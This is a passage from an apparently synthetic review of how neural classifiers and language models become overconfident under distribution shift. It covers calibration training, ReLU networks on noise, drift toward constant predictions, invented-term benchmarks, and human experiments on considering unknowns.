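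The 30B model was almost equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA, but its overconfidence was about 10 points higher on TriviaQA, so difficulty alone doesn't determine the error. A science problem may call for step-by-step reasoning like that in the mathematics training, so the same signs of success would still apply, while trivia depends on recall. This explanation fits PMM theory but is a guess, and the size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 198 GPQA questions.

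The model's confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 80% on mathematics. The signs the model used to judge its answers seem to have become less reliable but kept their order of reliability, so its confidence was too high even though it ranked the answers well.

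Errors were by far the largest on SimpleQA, a dataset built to favour questions that earlier models got wrong. That selection and the move from mathematics to obscure facts probably both contributed.

Outdated signs cannot explain everything in the table. Before reasoning, the 30B model reported 93% confidence on mathematics and 88% on SimpleQA, although its accuracy was 82% on mathematics and 5% on SimpleQA. It was overconfident by more than 11 points even on mathematics. Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works well on new tasks because the first estimate teaches a model to judge whether it can solve a question. The 30B model's first estimates count against this, since they hardly varied between tests.

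Good calibration on the training task does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. When the team swapped the targets for the two confidences, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics was 2.4 points, slightly better than CALIBER's 2.8. On SimpleQA, it was 52.9, compared with CALIBER's 29.6. The targets may not fully explain these differences, because the swapped version also received rewards for right answers during its first 400 training steps, while CALIBER did not.

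*RL-ARC* (2026) takes a related approach, with a reward that uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### From easy science questions to hard ones

In all these experiments, the subject of the questions changed along with their difficulty. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) include a shift within one subject, school science. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge contains the questions that both a text-search method and a word co-occurrence method failed to answer, and ARC-Easy contains the rest. The training set therefore lacked many of the questions on which simple cues mislead.

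Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option, not a number it writes. The table shows ordinary fine-tuning and the team's own method, EUA-Cal. EUA-Cal saves an early version of the model, which tends to be better calibrated, and penalises later versions for moving too far from the early version's predictions. It also uses the early version's internal features to estimate how uncertain each answer should be.

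| Test, after training on ARC-Easy | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5 points | 92.7% | 1.7 points |
| SciQ (science questions) | 92.4% | 6.7 points | 92.2% | 2.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3 points | 77.6% | 9.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 points | 73.1% | 12.5 points |

With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the calibration error on ARC-Challenge came from the fine-tuning rather than the shift. The shift appeared to nearly triple ECE, but ECE was still 17.2 points when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself. On SciQ, continued fine-tuning raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4%, while ECE rose from 2.8 to 6.3 points. We would expect this if the model was memorising its training questions and becoming too certain in general.

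EUA-Cal largely removes that problem, so it shows the effect of the shift more clearly. With this method, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge and 9.3 after training on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, which was about as easy for the model as ARC-Easy, the corresponding figures were 2.2 and 2.5. Moving to new questions therefore did little harm to calibration unless the questions were also harder and more misleading.

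That fits PMM theory, but it doesn't separate the effect of item selection from the effect of difficulty, because ARC-Challenge questions are both selected and hard, like the general-knowledge questions in the German cities experiments. A fairer comparison would use a set of ARC-Easy questions on which Llama has the same accuracy.

### The direction of the error

Where we can determine the direction of the error, models are usually overconfident on tasks harder than their training questions and underconfident on easier ones, as predicted. The main exception is Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model, which was underconfident on harder mathematics problems.

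Several of the published results lack the figures needed to check whether models are overconfident under shift. Xie and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuned models as overconfident, but they report accuracy and ECE without mean confidence for the shifted tests, so the direction of EUA-Cal's remaining error is uncertain. Damani and colleagues also omit mean confidence, which leaves the direction uncertain whenever accuracy is near the middle of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* omits it too. CALIBER is unusual in reporting separate figures for right and wrong answers, which allow a full check.

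Even complete figures would not establish that outdated signs caused the errors. If researchers infer from the model's overconfidence that a sign has become less reliable, no result could count against PMM theory. To test the theory, they would need to choose a sign in advance, such as whether two methods of solving a problem give the same answer. They could then measure how often answers with that sign are right in training and on the new task, and use the difference to predict the model's overconfidence before looking at its confidence reports.

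## Inputs far from the training data

Trivia questions have little in common with mathematics problems, but both have short answers that a language model may have learned. When an image classifier receives random noise, by contrast, no cue it has learned should apply. In PMM theory, a person without a usable cue guesses and reports 50% confidence, which is right for a blind guess between two options. With ten options, the equivalent is 10%. Noise has no correct label, so accuracy on it means little, and it is more useful to compare a network's confidence with that of a blind guess.

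### Confidence that grows with the size of the input

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common type of network can do the opposite of guessing. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The other steps in such a network are linear, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits follow a simple rule,

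$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ differ from region to region. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a steady rate, and the one that grows fastest pulls ahead of the others.

Suppose a network receives a single number $x$, and in the last region the logits are $0.9x$ for "cat" and $0.5x+1$ for "dog". The gap between them is $0.4x-1$.

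| $x$ | Gap between logits | Confidence in "cat" | Confidence with a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 20 | 7 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 40 | 15 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

If all the training data lay below 5, the network's confidence in its prediction for an input of 20 would still be almost 100%. With temperature scaling, confidence still rises, but only at inputs farther from the training data.

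The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. For almost every starting input, confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input grows, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$. Classes with identical rows would have logits that grow at the same rate. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which the pixel values of an image can't do.

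Some network designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on how close an input is to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves away from those examples.

They then measured the confidence of ordinary ReLU networks on noise.

| Training images | Mean confidence, familiar images | Mean confidence, noise | Blind guess | Typical enlargement needed for 99.9% confidence |
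|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10% | 1.5 times |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10% | 28.1 times |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10% | 8.1 times |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1% | 9.9 times |

For the last column, they multiplied the pixel values of noise images until confidence reached 99.9%. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When they clipped the values back to that range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

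A network can learn to be less confident on some unfamiliar inputs. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the CIFAR-10 training data and penalised high confidence on them and on close variants, mean confidence on noise fell to 10%, the level of a blind guess among ten classes. Mean confidence fell from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers but remained at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100. The network had apparently learned to lower its confidence only on inputs that looked unlike photographs.

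### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often move towards one constant answer, which they call the optimal constant solution:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

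This is the prediction with the lowest average training loss among those that ignore the input. For a classifier with log loss, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each 10%, as a blind guess would. If 70% of the training pictures were cats, it would give "cat" 70%.

The experiments used eight datasets, including blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin photographs from other countries and product reviews by new customers. Convolutional networks processed the images, and a transformer processed the text. Unfamiliarity was measured by training a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

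The product reviews are weaker evidence than the other seven datasets. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The team's explanation is that the weights respond strongly to the few patterns that matter in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the team calculated what the biases alone would produce, the result was close to the optimal constant solution. In a simplified theoretical model, the final bias depends on the classes of the training examples nearest the boundary between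 classes. It matches the constant only if those examples have the same mixture of classes as the whole training set.

The drift has exceptions. When the team altered digits to fool a network, the signal became stronger and predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces for a network that estimates age. Its estimates rose, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. In PMM theory's terms, the noise had created a misleading cue, whereas blur had removed cues.

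### Large inputs and unfamiliar ones

The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the training data. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, the input becomes larger, whereas in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, it stays about the same size but its content becomes less familiar. If the gap between two logits equals the size of the input multiplied by how well it matches the learned patterns, the first change widens the gap and the second narrows it.

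| Input | Size | Match | Gap between logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar photograph | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Unfamiliar photograph, 20 times larger | 200 | 0.03 | 6 | 99.8% |

The same networks showed both effects when tested on noise. Before enlargement, all four were less confident on noise than on familiar images, as the drift towards a constant predicts. But the drift was far from complete. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell by only 12 points, and it would have had to fall by 85 to match a blind guess.

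More recently, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gave a proof about tabular foundation models, which classify the rows of a table after seeing labelled examples. It shows that a single-layer version makes the same prediction for every input far enough from those examples. The result covers only the extreme limit, and the models in use have several layers. A constant prediction may also be miscalibrated, because the mix of classes among distant inputs may differ from the mix in the examples.

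### Which human explanations fail on noise

Item selection doesn't explain overconfidence on random noise. A misleading quiz question is an exception in a reference class where the cue usually works, but random noise belongs to no class in which the network has learned what the right answer usually is. The noise images also weren't chosen because they fooled the network, so a fresh random draw should give about the same confidence.

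Random error in reports is hardly a better explanation. Suppose a ten-class network had an underlying confidence of 10% on noise inputs, and its reports contained as much random error as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. The error could only raise the reported confidence, since confidence with ten classes can't go below 10%, but the average would still be only about 16%. The three ten-class networks averaged between 46% and 83%.

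Insufficient adjustment describes the results better, because confidence falls on noise but not far enough. Enlarging an image also resembles increasing the strength of evidence without increasing its weight. However, Griffin and Tversky's students knew how many times the coin had been spun and didn't take enough account of it. An ordinary classifier has never had to learn that noise is worthless as evidence, so saying that it neglects reliability adds little to the explanation based on the network's weights and biases.

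### Default answers in language models

Language models can also fall back on a default, but fine-tuning can change that default. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the right answer a low probability before fine-tuning. In one copy's training data, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another copy's data, half were B and half were C.

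On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second copy's moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, a model that fully adopted the second default would be 50% confident but right only 25% of the time. So a default learned from one set of unfamiliar questions is calibrated only on similar questions.

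Rewards can also determine whether a model guesses or abstains. The team gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining scored −3 and abstained more often if it scored 0. PMM theory treats the 50% report as part of how people judge, but a language model has to learn its equivalent.

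### Invented terms and unanswerable questions

An invented term is a good test of this default because nobody can know anything about it. Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 for *PhantomBench*, including "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked models either whether the thing existed or what its properties were. The table shows how often models treated an invented technical term as real.

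| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |

Every model did worse when the question presupposed that the term existed. Item selection may help explain this result, unlike the results on noise. People usually ask what a word means because they have come across it, so being asked is a good cue that the word is real, but Jung and Gonen chose only cases where that cue is wrong.

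The terms also consist of familiar parts, and familiarity may raise a model's confidence without adding knowledge. Hoffrage's students made a similar mistake when they recognised two American cities but knew nothing else about either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a possible mechanism, in which a model declines to answer by default unless signals for a known name switch off the refusal. A half-familiar name can trigger those signals even when the model lacks the facts. Models' rates of abstaining on invented names correlated at .76 with their rates on rare real names but at only .32 with their rates on common ones, which is consistent with a role for familiarity.

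A model can treat a term as real without being confident about it. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four families of open models to state their confidence. It was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, moderate on known facts, and lower on unknowable questions, such as what is in the next room. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 28% to 36% of the time. That figure depends on how many plausible inventions the test contains, so it doesn't show that models are generally more confident when they are wrong. The difference between plausible inventions and unknowable questions is more informative, because it suggests that models lower their confidence when a cue is plainly missing but not when something looks like a cue.

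Models often have the information they need to do better. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured the probability a model gave to "real" when asked whether something was real or fictional. The average was 94 points higher for real things than for invented ones. The gap shrank to 62 points in copies trained on confident documents about things that don't exist, mostly because these copies gave "real" a higher probability for invented things. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B misjudged only five of 156 real, fictional and made-up names when asked directly.

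Training for reasoning may make it harder for models to act on such information. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 sets of questions with problems such as false premises or unknown answers, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models' internal states distinguish problems that can't be solved, but the models often fail to say so. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily the cause. GPT-OSS made fewer errors with medium reasoning effort than with low, although that comparison leaves out responses that ran too long to finish.

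Some newer models are much better at declining to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that leading models almost never claimed to recognise invented people and papers, while smaller open models made up more. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsensical questions at least half the time, and that new Claude models then began to object more than 70% of the time.

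A model's stated confidence can tell us little beyond whether it declined to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that models report almost zero confidence when they say they don't know, but high confidence in many wrong answers.

The evidence on confidence is weaker for models that answer questions about images. *VisionTrap* (2025) infers overconfidence on unanswerable questions from how often models used assertive words such as "is" and "shows". But "is" is common in any English text, and the more tentative "suggests" appeared more often than "shows".

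### Asking people to consider what they do not know

People also overlook missing evidence, and Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this is a separate cause of overconfidence. They propose that the more a person notices what she doesn't know, the closer her confidence should move to $1/n$ for a question with $n$ options. The constant prediction of a network trained on $n$ equally common classes is also $1/n$ for each class.

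In one experiment, 254 people answered eight four-option questions. Some first wrote down two missing facts that would have helped them, and others wrote down two reasons for an option they had rejected.

| Instruction | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | +23.5 points |
| Consider what you do not know | 56.8% | 41.3% | +15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | +17.2 points |

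Both instructions helped, but only thinking about unknowns lowered confidence. The questions were hard and not a random sample, so a further experiment used two-option questions drawn at random from a pool of 778,169. Thinking about unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, and thinking about the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. The difference between these reductions wasn't statistically significant.

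The instruction seemed to lower confidence mainly where people were overconfident. It cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on topics where people were usually overconfident, while the overconfidence score on the other topics moved only from −2.6 to −3.9. That makes the instruction more promising than a uniform reduction in confidence, though the evidence that its effect differed between the two groups of topics was borderline (p = .063).

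Walters and colleagues point out that the method can work only if people know enough to recognise what is missing. Someone who has never heard of enriched uranium can't list it as an unknown when judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. An ordinary image classifier has a similar limitation when given noise, because it wasn't trained to recognise inputs that have no right label.

Language models are more like people who need a reminder, since many can tell that a term is invented when asked. Jung and Gonen asked about existence and meaning separately, so their results don't show whether asking about existence first would affect a model's confidence when it explains the term. A direct test would be to ask a model whether a term exists before asking what it means, then compare its confidence with that of a model asked only for the meaning. The test should include rare real terms, because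 a model that had only become more cautious would lose confidence in those too.
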